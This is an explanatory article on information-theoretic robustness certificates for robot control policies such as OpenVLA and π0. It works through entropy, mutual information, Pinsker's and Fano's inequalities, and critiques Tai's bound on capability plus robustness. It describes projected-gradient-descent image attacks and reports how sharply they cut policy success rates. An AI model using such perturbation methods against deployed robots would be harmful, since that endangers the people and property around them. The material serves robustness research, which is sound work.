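# Information-theoretic robustness certificates for learned robot control policies

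## Robot policies, input perturbations and the information measures behind the bounds

A robot control policy is a rule that turns what a robot observes into what it does next. In a learned policy, the rule is a neural network fitted to data, most often recordings of people steering a robot through a task. These networks do well in familiar scenes but can fail badly when the camera image changes slightly, sometimes too little for a person to notice. Information-theoretic robustness certificates aim to put proven limits on how badly a policy can fail, using information theory, the mathematics of how much one signal reveals about another. Some results guarantee the behaviour of one particular policy, while others limit what any policy could achieve and are less useful for deciding whether to switch on a given robot.

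### How OpenVLA turns an image into an action

Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that take a camera image and a written instruction and output a robot action. OpenVLA, released in 2024, is convenient to study because its weights, training code and data are public and because, according to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), many later systems used it as their backbone.

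*OpenVLA* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, describes three parts that run in sequence. The first, an encoder, turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into feature vectors using two pretrained vision networks side by side. DINOv2 contributes fine spatial detail, and SigLIP contributes more information about what the objects are. Each network produces 256 vectors, one per image patch, and the model joins the two vectors for each patch into a longer one. A small network called the projector converts these longer vectors into the format that the language model accepts. The language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, reads the converted vectors along with an instruction such as "put eggplant into pot" and outputs the action. The policy receives only the current image at each time step, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes.

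OpenVLA uses a language model, which can only emit tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it must represent motion as tokens. Each action is seven numbers, six for the change in position and orientation of the robot's hand and one for the gripper. For each number, OpenVLA divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins and assigns each bin a token, replacing the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary. If, for illustration, the range for forward motion were −2 cm to +2 cm, each bin would be about 0.16 mm wide. Choosing a neighbouring bin by mistake would hardly matter, but choosing a distant one would. The cross-entropy training loss doesn't distinguish between these errors, because it depends only on the probability the model assigns to the demonstrated token.

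The model normally picks the most probable token each time, so the same image and instruction always give the same action. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduced a successor, OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous values instead of action tokens. Newer benchmarks tend to test OpenVLA-OFT.

### What perturbations do to these policies

Most of the tests run on the simulated manipulation benchmark from *LIBERO* (2023), which also introduced a procedure for generating new tasks. Robustness studies commonly use four of the benchmark's suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), each with ten tasks. The simulator checks whether the robot reached the goal, and the score is the share of episodes that succeed.

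A perturbation δ is a change added to the input, and the attack budget ε is its maximum allowed size. With a budget of 8/255, each colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can change by at most 8 levels. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the most harmful δ within the budget. In each of a fixed number of steps, it computes how the policy's error responds to each pixel, shifts every pixel in the direction that increases the error, and trims the total change back to the budget.

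Tai (2026) opens *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* by citing a result from Wang and colleagues (2024), in which a PGD attack at 16/255 cut OpenVLA's success on LIBERO from 95% to under 5%.

Perturbations that no adversary chooses can also greatly reduce a policy's success rate. *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests several VLAs on LIBERO under 17 perturbations affecting camera images, instructions, the environment and the robot's motor commands. The model π0, which generates continuous actions by gradually transforming random noise, succeeded in 96.0% of undisturbed episodes and in 62.6% on average under perturbation. OpenVLA averaged 34.4% under perturbation and succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes with heavy random noise on the image. π0 succeeded in 93.7% of episodes with motion blur, but in 20.8%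 when one in ten pixels was dead.

When Guo and colleagues retrained OpenVLA on a shifting mix of perturbations, including PGD changes of up to 8/255, its success rate under the same image noise rose from 0.8% to 60.9%. This large gain was measured on a kind of disturbance included in the training, so it does not guarantee robustness to untested disturbances.

Newer models are still vulnerable to perturbations. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs under 22 perturbations at three strengths, over 93,800 episodes. Success rates ranged from 79% to 97% without perturbation and from 39.7% to 62.7% with it. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 92.5% to 48.6%. It kept 60.5% of its unperturbed success rate under the mildest motion blur and 2.2% under the strongest. Physical robots show the same weakness, though the evidence is more limited. In *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), the model π0.5, a successor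 to π0, completed a pick-and-place task in all ten trials with normal cameras, but in only two of ten when the external camera's view lagged by one planning cycle.

A policy's overall success rate can also stay the same when the outcomes of individual episodes change. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) paired every disturbed episode with a clean one that had the same starting state and random seed. Under one change of camera angle, 8 of 80 episodes changed outcome, but the overall success rate was unchanged because four went from failure to success and four from success to failure.

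Most of these disturbances fall far outside the small pixel limits used in the proofs. The image noise in the test by Guo and colleagues has a standard deviation of 70 levels, so half of all colour values shift by more than about 47 levels before clipping, while the largest limit in Tai's experiments is 16 levels. A rotated or outdated image also exceeds that limit wherever a sharp edge in the scene has moved. Bounds on a policy's response to image changes do not cover noise in the motor commands, which Guo and colleagues found to be the most damaging category.

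### Certificates and ceilings

A certificate is a proof that a given policy's output changes by no more than a stated amount for every allowed perturbation, including those that no attack has tried. Take a toy policy that reads three brightness values x₁, x₂ and x₃, each between 0 and 1, and moves the hand forward by 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ centimetres. If each brightness value can change by at most 8/255, the command can change by at most (2 + 1 + 1) × 8/255, or about 0.13 cm. Repeating this calculation through the layers of a network with billions of parameters tends to give limits too large to be useful, which is one reason to look for other methods.

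A ceiling is a proven upper limit on how well any policy can perform. Suppose the correct move is left or right with equal probability, and the robot's only sensor shows the correct direction 90% of the time. Then no policy that relies on this sensor can be right more than 90% of the time, however large the network or long the training. The ceiling applies even to policies that nobody has built yet, but it does not guarantee that any policy will perform well.

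A policy that always moves left shows the difference between a robustness certificate and a ceiling on accuracy. Its certificate is perfect because its output never changes, whatever happens to the sensor, but it is right half the time, below the 90% ceiling.

Tai's result is a single upper bound, for all VLAs, on the sum of a capability term and a robustness term. The preprint calls the loosest form of this bound "a ceiling guarantee", which is easy to misread because the bound guarantees a maximum and does not make any deployed policy safer.

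### Entropy, mutual information and the data processing inequality

Entropy measures how uncertain a random quantity is. If the outcome a has probability p(a), the entropy is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. When left and right are equally likely to be correct, the entropy of the correct move is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. When left is correct 90% of the time it drops to 0.33 nats, and when left is always correct it is zero. OpenVLA's seven tokens, with 256 choices each, can have an entropy of at most 7 × ln 256, about 38.8 nats, and they would reach it only if every combination were equally likely.

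Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for somebody who knows Y. Let X be the correct move, with left and right equally likely, and Y the reading of the 90% sensor. Before the reading the uncertainty is 0.69 nats and after it 0.33, so the mutual information is 0.37 nats. A sensor that is right nine times in ten therefore supplies only a little over half of the information that would settle the question. Mutual information is zero when the variables are independent, and it is the same whichever of the two comes first.

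The data processing inequality is the workhorse of the ceilings. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Suppose the sensor's reading, which matches the correct move with probability 0.9, travels down a faulty wire that flips it one time in ten. The received reading matches the correct move with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and their mutual information falls from 0.37 to 0.22 nats. No processing after the wire can recover the lost information without another observation of the scene.

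In OpenVLA, an encoder turns the image into features, which pass through a projector and a language model to produce action tokens. For a fixed instruction, no information about the scene enters after the image, so the tokens cannot contain more information about the image than the features do, and the features cannot contain more than the pixels. This inequality limits how much information the features and tokens contain but does not measure how useful it is. Features are worth computing because a language model can do far more with them than with raw pixels.

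### KL divergence, total variation and Pinsker's inequality

Two further measures compare probability distributions, for instance a policy's actions before and after a perturbation. Suppose that a policy with some randomness in it closes the gripper with probability 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one. Call the two distributions P and Q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

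D(P‖Q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)] = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23 nats.

Swapping P and Q gives 0.31, so the order matters. The divergence is infinite if an outcome is possible under P but impossible under Q. Mutual information is the KL divergence of the joint distribution of X and Y from the distribution they would have if they were independent.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. In the gripper example it is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. An operator can use it directly, because the probability of failure, however failure is defined, cannot rise by more than this distance.

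Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(D(P‖Q)/2).

Here Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by √(0.23/2), about 0.34, a little above the true 0.3. KL divergence is useful because the divergences of independent parts, such as independently perturbed pixels, add, while total variation distances do not combine so neatly. The bound becomes uninformative once the divergence reaches 2 nats, because it is then at least 1, and total variation distance never exceeds 1.

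Both measures obey a data processing rule of their own. If two input distributions pass through the same policy, the resulting action distributions are no further apart than the inputs were. This suggests a way to certify a network of any size, because a bound on the divergence between the clean and perturbed inputs also bounds the divergence between the actions. The method gives no useful certificate for OpenVLA as it stands, because a single image is a distribution with all its probability on one point. Two different images are therefore at total variation distance 1, the maximum, however similar they look, and the bound on the actions is also 1. The method needs input distributions that overlap, so it appears in work on smoothed policies, which run on inputs with deliberately added random noise.

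A limit on one decision also weakens over an episode, because each action changes the next image and the total variation distances of successive decisions can add up. Episodes in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues last up to 220 steps. If a policy makes a new decision at every step and a perturbation shifts each decision by at most 0.01 in total variation, the limit for a 220-step episode is 2.2, which is useless because total variation never exceeds 1. To keep the limit on the change in the probability of success below 0.1, each decision would have to shift by less than about 0.00045.

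## The mutual-information bound on capability plus robustness

Tai's bound concerns three actions. The policy outputs A for the clean observation X, which includes the camera image and the instruction, and Ã for the perturbed observation X̃ = X + δ. An expert facing the clean observation would choose A*. All three vary because the robot meets many different scenes. Theorem 1 in Tai's preprint relates them:

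I(A*; A) + I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ) ≤ H(A*) + I(X; X̃).

The capability term, I(A*; A), measures how much the policy's action reveals about the expert's. The two actions don't have to match, so a policy that swaps the expert's left and right moves scores as well as a perfect copy. The robustness term, I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ), is the information that the clean and perturbed actions share, minus the information that the clean action shares with the perturbation itself (the leakage). The right-hand side, the budget, is the entropy of the expert's action plus the channel term, which measures how much the perturbed observation reveals about the clean one.

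The 30 May 2026 version has a copyright line from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs a large AI conference. The line comes with the conference's template, so it does not show that reviewers accepted the paper. The proof is short enough to check by hand.

### The proof in three steps

The capability term cannot exceed the expert's entropy:

I(A*; A) = H(A*) − H(A* | A) ≤ H(A*).

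When actions come from a finite list, the uncertainty that remains about the expert's action is never negative, so the capability term cannot exceed the total uncertainty about that action. For example, if the expert moves left or right equally often, no policy has a capability term above 0.69 nats.

To limit the information shared by the two actions, Tai applies the data processing inequality twice:

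I(A; Ã) ≤ I(A; X̃) ≤ I(X; X̃).

The policy computes Ã from X̃, so Ã cannot contain more information about A than X̃ does. It also computes A from X, so A cannot contain more information about X̃ than X does. Therefore, the two actions cannot share more information than the two observations do.

Finally, mutual information is never negative, so dropping −I(A; δ) cannot lower the left-hand side. Adding the three results gives the theorem. The argument does not depend on cameras, language models or robots, so the same inequality would hold for other controllers, such as a thermostat. The attack budget ε affects the bound only through the channel term.

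### What the policy may see

Both uses of the data processing inequality require that the policy receive only X in the clean run and only X̃ in the perturbed run. Suppose X stood for the camera image alone, while the policy also read the robot's joint angles. An attacker could black out the image, reducing the channel term to zero, but the two actions would still share information because both depend on the same joint angles, so the inequality could fail. Counting every input as part of X fixes this, but it adds the entropy of any input that the attacker leaves alone to the budget. OpenVLA has no extra inputs, but the version of OpenVLA-OFT that Tai tests also reads a second camera and the robot's own state.

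For policies with random outputs, such as π0, Tai also requires the randomness behind Ã to be independent of the clean run. Without this condition, if a policy ignored the image and chose its action by coin toss, its actions in two runs with the same random seed would share 0.69 nats of mutual information, even if the perturbation had destroyed the image. The paired tests in *RoboCasa-Shift* reuse the seed, so the theorem does not cover them for random policies.

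Tai's bound also implicitly requires that the attacker not see the random draw behind the clean action. Suppose an image has two pixels, of which the left is 0 or 1 at random and the right is always 0. When the right pixel is 0, the policy chooses between move 0 and move 1 by a coin toss. When the right pixel is 1, it makes the move shown by the left pixel. An attacker who sees the coin can write its result into the left pixel and set the right pixel to 1. The clean and perturbed actions then always agree, so they share 0.69 nats. The leakage is 0.35 nats, which leaves a robustness term of 0.35. The perturbed image contains no information about the original, so the channel term is zero. If the expert always makes the same move, the whole budget is also zero, and the bound fails. OpenVLA avoids this problem because it chooses actions deterministically.

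Tai's description of the budget as independent of the policy is correct for a perturbation chosen without regard to the policy, such as random noise of a given strength. But PGD designs δ against a particular policy, so changing the policy changes X̃ and usually the channel term. Two policies under PGD attack therefore usually have different budgets, unless a single limit on the channel term covers both attacks.

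### When the two sides are equal

The two sides are equal only if nothing is lost at any step of the proof, which gives three conditions:

- The policy's action determines the expert's action completely, so that H(A* | A) = 0.
- The two actions share everything that the two observations share, so that I(A; Ã) = I(X; X̃).
- The policy's clean action is independent of the perturbation, so that I(A; δ) = 0.

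Tai also states the condition on the expert's action as a requirement that A be a "sufficient statistic" for A*, meaning that A keeps everything the observation reveals about A*. This is too weak to guarantee equality. A policy that follows the 90% sensor meets the condition, but its capability term is 0.37 nats, compared with the expert's 0.69. Equality also requires the observation to determine what the expert would do, which fails whenever human demonstrators act differently in scenes that look the same.

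An attack can adapt to the image without breaking the independence condition or leaving slack (a gap between the budget and the two measured terms), contrary to Tai's claim. Suppose an image contains a marker, which shows whether to go left or right, and a faint lamp that is on half the time whatever the marker shows. The attacker removes the lamp's light whenever it is on, so δ depends on the image but is independent of the marker. For a policy that follows the marker, the capability and robustness terms are 0.69 nats each and, allowing for rounding, add up to the full budget of 1.39 nats. Slack is still likely under PGD, because an attack that tries to change the action will usually depend on that action.

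Tai shows that equality is possible using a policy that copies its input. The observation takes finitely many values, the expert's action equals the observation, and the perturbation is independent of both. For example, suppose a pixel has brightness 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the expert moves the hand forward by that many centimetres. The perturbation adds 0 or 1 to the brightness, also with equal probability. The copying policy always matches the expert on clean images, so its capability term is 0.69 nats. A perturbed reading of 0 or 2 reveals the original brightness, while a reading of 1 leaves it uncertain, so the channel term is half of 0.69, or 0.35 nats. The robustness term is also 0.35 nats, because copying loses no information and there is no leakage. Both sides equal 1.04 nats, even though half the perturbed actions are a centimetre too long.

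### Quantised actions, continuous actions and whole episodes

If q is a fixed rule that rounds each action to one of a finite set of values, applying q to a policy's actions gives a policy with discrete actions, so the theorem applies to it. The expert's entropy after rounding is at most the logarithm of the number of possible values. OpenVLA's capability term is therefore at most 38.8 nats, the maximum for its seven tokens.

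Continuous actions need rounding because their differential entropy can be negative. If an expert's forward movement is uniformly distributed over an interval 0.5 cm wide, its differential entropy is ln 0.5, or −0.69 nats. A policy that copied the movement exactly would have infinite mutual information with the expert, so −0.69 cannot be an upper bound. Tai therefore rounds actions to a finite precision. For π0, the paper assumes eight numbers between −π and π, each rounded to the nearest 0.001 radians. Each number has about 6,283 possible values, so the expert's entropy is at most 8 × ln 6,283, or about 70 nats.

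Rounding ten times more finely would raise this limit to about 88 nats without changing the robot or the policy. Because the limit depends on the chosen precision, comparing 70 nats for π0 with 38.8 for OpenVLA is little help in judging which policy can do more. Tai expects a "trade-off cliff" to appear earlier in policies that output tokens, because their capability ceiling is lower. But a lower capability limit does not imply an earlier cliff, because it does not change the limit on robustness.

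For an episode of T steps, Tai applies the theorem to each step, conditional on the observations and actions so far, and adds the results:

Σ (capability + robustness at step t) ≤ Σ [H(A*ₜ | past) + I(Xₜ; X̃ₜ | past)].

The past in this formula is that of the undisturbed episode. In a real attack, a changed action at one step alters the next image, so the attacked robot soon has a different past. The formula describes T separate tests, each of which perturbs one frame of an episode that was undisturbed until then. It also adds the steps together, so a policy with no robustness at the moment of grasping could make up for it in the total by being robust while moving through empty space.

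### Whether capability and robustness trade off

In line with the preprint's title, Tai concludes that any change of architecture must trade capability against robustness within a fixed budget. This would be a natural reading if the theorem limited only their sum. With capability on the horizontal axis and robustness on the vertical, a limit on the sum is a sloping line, and a policy on that line can gain capability only by losing robustness, or the reverse.

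The proof, however, limits each term separately. Capability is at most H(A*) and robustness is at most I(X; X̃), so every policy lies inside a rectangle that touches the sloping line only at its top right corner, where both terms are at their maximum. In the brightness example, the rectangle is 0.69 nats wide and 0.35 nats high, and the copying policy sits at that corner. The limit on robustness stays at 0.35 nats as capability rises from zero to 0.69. Since a policy can reach maximum capability in this task without losing robustness, no theorem that covers every task can show that capability always reduces robustness.

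The slack is therefore the sum of two shortfalls, H(A*) minus capability and I(X; X̃) minus robustness, and the theorem does not link them. In Tai's simulations with linear policies, the best reported case used 93.4% of the budget. The two shortfalls together made up the other 6.6%, so both terms must have been close to their limits.

Tai's claim holds for a policy that already uses the whole budget, because the sum cannot grow and any gain in one term would require an equal loss in the other. But such a policy is at the corner of the rectangle, where neither term can grow, so no exchange takes place. Below the budget, the theorem allows both terms to rise together, and Tai's estimates put OpenVLA thousands of nats below the budget computed from pixels.

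A trade-off between capability and robustness can still exist for reasons the theorem does not capture. Suppose a robot sees a red light and a green light, each on or off at random, and the expert moves left when the red light is on and right when it is off. The perturbation scrambles the red light completely and leaves the green one alone. A policy with only two possible actions can follow the red light and score 0.69 nats for capability and zero for robustness, or follow the green light and score the reverse. No two-action policy gets full capability together with any robustness, even though the theorem's bound on their sum is 1.39 nats, which allows 0.69 for each. The trade-off disappears if the robot has four actions, such as left or right at slow or fast speed, because it can choose its direction by the red light and its speed by the green one. It then scores 0.69 nats on both measures,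 although its direction is still random under the perturbation.

### A task where the data force a trade-off

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which Tai cites as the closest earlier work, shows a trade-off between robustness and accuracy for classifiers that must guess a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1. One input feature, x₁, equals the label with probability p, for instance 95%. Each of the d other features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

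With 10,000 such features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.06 can move each weak feature by 0.06 against the label. The average then has mean −0.03y, and its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. A shift of this size cannot change the sign of x₁, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

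The theorem covers every classifier, including any neural network. If a classifier is wrong on at most a share r of clean inputs, it is right on at most a share pr/(1 − p) of attacked inputs, provided the attacker can shift each feature by at least 2η. With p = 0.95, this limit is 19r. The limit comes from inputs where x₁ and the weak features disagree. They disagree on 5% of clean inputs, where the weak features are right, and on 95% of attacked inputs, where x₁ is right. The classifier cannot tell whether an input has been attacked, so it must treat both kinds of disagreement alike. A classifier with 1% clean errors can side with x₁ in at most 20% of disagreements, so it is right on at most 19% of attacked inputs. Siding with x₁ more often would raise its accuracy under attack but lower its clean accuracy. Errors on inputs where x₁ and the weak features agree gain far less accuracy under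 attack, so they do not raise the limit.

Here the limit on accuracy under attack falls as clean accuracy rises above 95%. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy can also be right on 95% of attacked inputs, but the limit is 76% at 96% clean accuracy, 19% at 99%, and zero at 100%. More data would not help, because the limit comes from the distribution itself. Tai's inequality gives no limit for the same task and attack. The features are continuous, and the perturbed features narrow the originals down to two possibilities, so the channel term is infinite.

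Tsipras and colleagues also found a trade-off in real image data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a normally trained network classified 92.2% of clean images correctly, but none under a PGD attack at 8/255. A network trained on attacked images scored 79.6% on clean images and 41.9% under attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, training on attacked images instead improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples.

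These experiments do not show that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that images of different classes lie well apart in real image datasets. If they lie more than twice the attack budget apart, no attacked image can be within reach of two classes, so some classifier can be both accurate and robust. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the attack makes the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy in practice to training methods, which either let the network's output change sharply near the data or generalise poorly to new images.

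*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) gives an upper bound on the distance, in the input space, between robust two-class classifiers and the Bayes classifier, the most accurate one possible. For flexible enough classifiers, this distance is at most of order ε or √ε, depending on how regular the Bayes classifier is, so it shrinks to zero as the attack budget ε does. This is compatible with the steep trade-off in the 10,000-feature example, where the attack budget is small compared with x₁ but twice the mean of each weak feature.

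For VLAs, Tai reports that adversarial fine-tuning typically recovers 10–50% of the lost robustness and lowers performance on clean tasks by 5–15%. The theorem does not explain this drop. Some of it may come from the task, if a small perturbation can make scenes that require different actions look alike, and some may come from the training method. Robot images may often be well separated, because moving an object by even one pixel changes the pixel values along its sharp edges by more than the attack budget. The likely exceptions are moments when the scene stays still but the expert's action changes, such as a pause just before the gripper closes.

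## Whether shared information between actions measures stability

In Tai's bound, a policy counts as robust when its clean and attacked actions share a lot of information. An operator usually wants to know whether the robot will still do roughly the same thing when somebody tampers with the image. These two criteria can give opposite results, even in a task with only two actions.

### Reversed actions and constant actions

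Suppose every image contains a marker that shows left or right with equal probability, and a corner pixel that is always dark. The expert follows the marker, and the attacker lights the corner pixel in every image. Three policies then score as follows:

| Policy | Capability term | Robustness term | Actions changed by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the marker | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats | 0% |
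| Follows the marker, but reverses when the corner pixel is lit | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats | 100% |
| Always moves left | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The perturbation is the same in every image, so it contains no information about the clean action and the leakage is zero throughout. The first two policies get the same scores because mutual information measures whether one action can be worked out from the other, and anyone who knows that the attack reverses every move can recover the original. The constant policy scores zero because an action that never varies carries no information.

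Slack doesn't distinguish the stable policy from the reversing one either. The budget here is 1.39 nats, so both have zero slack, which Tai treats as a sign of a Pareto-optimal policy (one that cannot improve one term without worsening the other). The constant policy uses none of the budget.

Mutual information also doesn't measure how far an attack moves an action. Suppose a hand movement is spread evenly over 256 bins, each 0.16 mm wide. An attack that always shifts the hand 1 cm to the right leaves mutual information unchanged, as long as the hand stays within its range. An attack that picks at random between the correct bin and its two neighbours reduces it by about ln 3, or 1.1 nats, but moves the hand by at most one bin, or 0.16 mm.

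Tai's own measurements on OpenVLA support the same conclusion. On LIBERO's Spatial suite, the estimated robustness term rose from 1.26 to 1.46 nats as the attack budget grew from 2/255 to 16/255. In separate test runs on the same suite, success fell from five of six episodes to none. Six episodes per setting is very few, and the rise in the estimate is only about twice the spread between random seeds, but a measure of stability should have fallen steeply.

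Tai argues that adversarial training raises the robustness term, but in Tai's experiment at 8/255 the term fell from 1.37 to 0.16 nats after OpenVLA trained on attacked images. The attack may have scrambled the retrained policy's actions more thoroughly, which would be a loss of stability, or the policy may have moved towards giving the same action for every input, which would be a gain. Either change would lower the term, so the drop alone does not show whether the policy became more stable.

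### What Fano's inequality proves

Fano's inequality is the standard link between mutual information and the probability of a wrong guess. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, survey its uses in proving that no algorithm can do better than a stated level. Here the "guess" is the attacked action Ã, and it is wrong whenever it differs from the clean action A. Let p be the probability of that, n the number of possible actions, and H₂(p) the entropy of an event with probability p. Then

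H(A | Ã) ≤ H₂(p) + p ln(n − 1).

To work out A from Ã, first ask whether the two are equal, which settles at most H₂(p) nats of uncertainty. If they differ, which happens a share p of the time, there are n − 1 candidates left, with an entropy of at most ln(n − 1). When the policy uses all n actions equally often, a slightly looser form is easier to read:

p ≥ 1 − [I(A; Ã) + ln 2] / ln n.

Suppose a policy spreads one action coordinate evenly over 256 bins, and the perturbed image retains at most 1 nat of information about the original. By the proof of Tai's theorem, the policy's actions on the two images also share at most 1 nat. If p is the probability that the perturbation changes the bin, Fano's inequality gives p ≥ 1 − 1.69/5.55. The bin therefore changes at least 69% of the time, regardless of how the designers trained the policy.

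With only two actions, the looser form is useless because its right-hand side is never positive. For this case, Scarlett and Cevher recommend the full inequality, which becomes H₂(p) ≥ ln 2 − I(A; Ã). If the actions share at most 0.35 nats of information, p is at least about 11%.

A small upper bound on I(A; Ã) can therefore prove that actions must change, but not that they stay the same, which would require an upper bound on p, the probability that the action changes. A lower bound on I(A; Ã) doesn't help, since the reversing policy has the largest possible I(A; Ã) and p = 1. The constant policy, with I(A; Ã) = 0 and p = 0, doesn't contradict Fano's inequality, because the inequality doesn't require any change when H(A) = 0.

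A change of one bin may not matter to the robot. Scarlett and Cevher also give a version that counts an error only when the guess is more than a chosen distance away. It replaces n with n divided by the largest number of actions within that distance of any one action. If the chosen distance is five bins, about 0.8 mm here, at most 11 bins are within that distance, and the bound becomes 1 − 1.69/ln(256/11), or 46%. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) extends this to continuous quantities by comparing volumes instead of counting bins. These versions still prove only that large changes must happen.

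Even this kind of proof is not possible with Tai's figures for OpenVLA under small pixel attacks. The upper bound on the channel term is thousands of nats, while the seven action tokens have an entropy of at most 38.8 nats, so Fano's inequality gives a negative number.

### What the leakage term measures

Tai subtracts I(A; δ) so that a policy cannot get a high robustness score by copying the perturbation into its action. Tai also wants the bound to apply sensibly to policies whose training ties the action to δ. The worry is reasonable, but A is the clean action, which the policy computes from the clean image, and copying δ would show up in the attacked action.

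Suppose the attacker lights the corner pixel at random half the time, and a policy moves right when the pixel is lit and left otherwise, so that under attack it only copies the perturbation. The pixel is always dark in clean images, so the clean action A is always left and shares no information with the attacked action. The policy's robustness score is therefore zero, and so is I(A; δ).

I(A; δ) measures how far the attacker's choice of perturbation depends on what the policy would have done. Including it in the robustness term can penalise a stable policy. Suppose the attacker lights the corner pixel only when the marker shows left, and the policy ignores that pixel. The attack never changes the policy's action, so I(A; Ã) is 0.69 nats. But the marker, and therefore the action, can be inferred from δ, so the leakage I(A; δ) is also 0.69 nats and the robustness term is zero.

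Something similar could happen under PGD. The attack shifts each of about 150,000 colour values in OpenVLA's input separately, in a pattern that depends on the image. If the full pattern identified the image, it would also identify a deterministic policy's action. I(A; δ) would then equal H(A), which is at least I(A; Ã), so the robustness term would be zero or negative however stable the policy was.

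The subtraction isn't needed for the theorem. Because leakage is never negative, the inequality without the subtraction is stronger, and Tai's version follows from it. Tai writes instead that removing the subtraction would only loosen the bound.

### Tai's tests of the leakage term

Tai tests the term with a simulated policy that mixes the scene with the perturbation:

A = (1 − λ)WX + λδ + noise,

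where the matrix W turns the observation into an action and λ sets how much of δ leaks in. With λ = 0.99 and the strongest perturbation, the leakage is 8.66 nats and I(A; Ã) is 6.39 nats. Tai concludes that without the subtraction, a policy that almost purely copies δ would get 6.39 nats of false robustness.

But A in this formula is the clean action, which the theorem assumes depends only on X. In the test, the clean action also contains δ, which breaks that assumption. Both numbers can be reproduced by hand with seven action dimensions, noise of standard deviation 0.3, and the same δ in the clean and attacked actions. The leakage is 7 × ½ ln(1 + 0.98/0.09), or 8.66 nats. The two actions have a correlation of 0.98/1.07 in each dimension, so they share 6.39 nats of information. Without δ, the clean action would contain only the scene at a weight of 0.01 plus noise. It would share almost no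 information with the attacked action, and there would be no false robustness to subtract.

On OpenVLA, Tai estimates the leakage from the maximum norm of δ, which is the largest shift in any single colour value. Tai's PGD attack takes ten steps, each a quarter of the attack budget ε, so any value that moves the same way in the first four steps reaches the limit. Each image has 150,000 values, and at least one will almost certainly reach it. The maximum norm is then always ε, and a constant contains no information about the action. This method would therefore produce an estimate near zero whatever the true leakage.

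The estimates in the main experiment were between −0.000022 and −0.00001 nats. Tai correctly points out that the maximum norm cannot contain more information about A than δ does, so using it makes the left-hand side larger and the test of the inequality stricter. That argument supports the check of the theorem, but not Tai's further conclusion that leakage is negligible in OpenVLA, which would need an upper bound on I(A; δ).

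### A capacity that certifies

A certificate has to follow the influence of δ on the attacked action, with the image held fixed. Take one image x and a policy with some randomness in it. Each allowed perturbation δ produces a distribution of actions, P_δ. In information theory, a random rule that turns an input into an output is a channel, so this is a channel from δ to the action. Its capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing δ can achieve:

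C = max I(δ; Ã), with X = x, over all probability distributions on the allowed δ.

If C is small, no attacker can steer the action much, because the action would otherwise reveal more about the attacker's choice. The redundancy-capacity theorem, which *Double Descent Risk and Volume Saturation Effects* (2020) credits to Clarke and Barron, makes this exact:

C = min over Q of max over δ of D(P_δ‖Q).

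There is a single distribution Q whose KL divergence from every P_δ is at most the capacity C. *Lower bounds on the Probability of Error for Classical and Classical-Quantum Channels* (2012) describes the capacity as an information radius, with Q as the centre of a ball that contains all the action distributions.

The centre is the average of the P_δ when δ is drawn from the distribution that maximises the mutual information. If some P_δ were further than C from this average, choosing that δ slightly more often would raise the mutual information above its maximum, C, which is impossible.

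Pinsker's inequality turns the radius into a total variation distance. Each P_δ is within √(C/2) of Q, so any two of them are within twice that:

TV(P_δ, P_δ′) ≤ √(2C).

Setting δ′ = 0 compares an attacked image with the clean one. If C = 0.02 nats, no allowed perturbation can shift the probability of any event by more than 0.2. For example, suppose an attacker can make a policy close the gripper with any probability from 0.4 to 0.6. The capacity is about 0.02 nats and the largest difference is 0.2, so the bound is almost exact.

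Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, prove the same √(2C) limit for differential privacy, which adds randomness to answers about a database so that no single entry has much influence on them. The robot's perturbation corresponds to the entry, and its action to the answer. They also derive the tightest limit, 1 − 2h⁻¹(ln 2 − C), where h⁻¹ gives the probability between 0 and ½ whose entropy is the number in brackets. The two limits are nearly equal at C = 0.02. At C = 0.5, the simple limit is 1, which makes it useless, but the tight one is 0.90. Above ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the tight limit is also 1.

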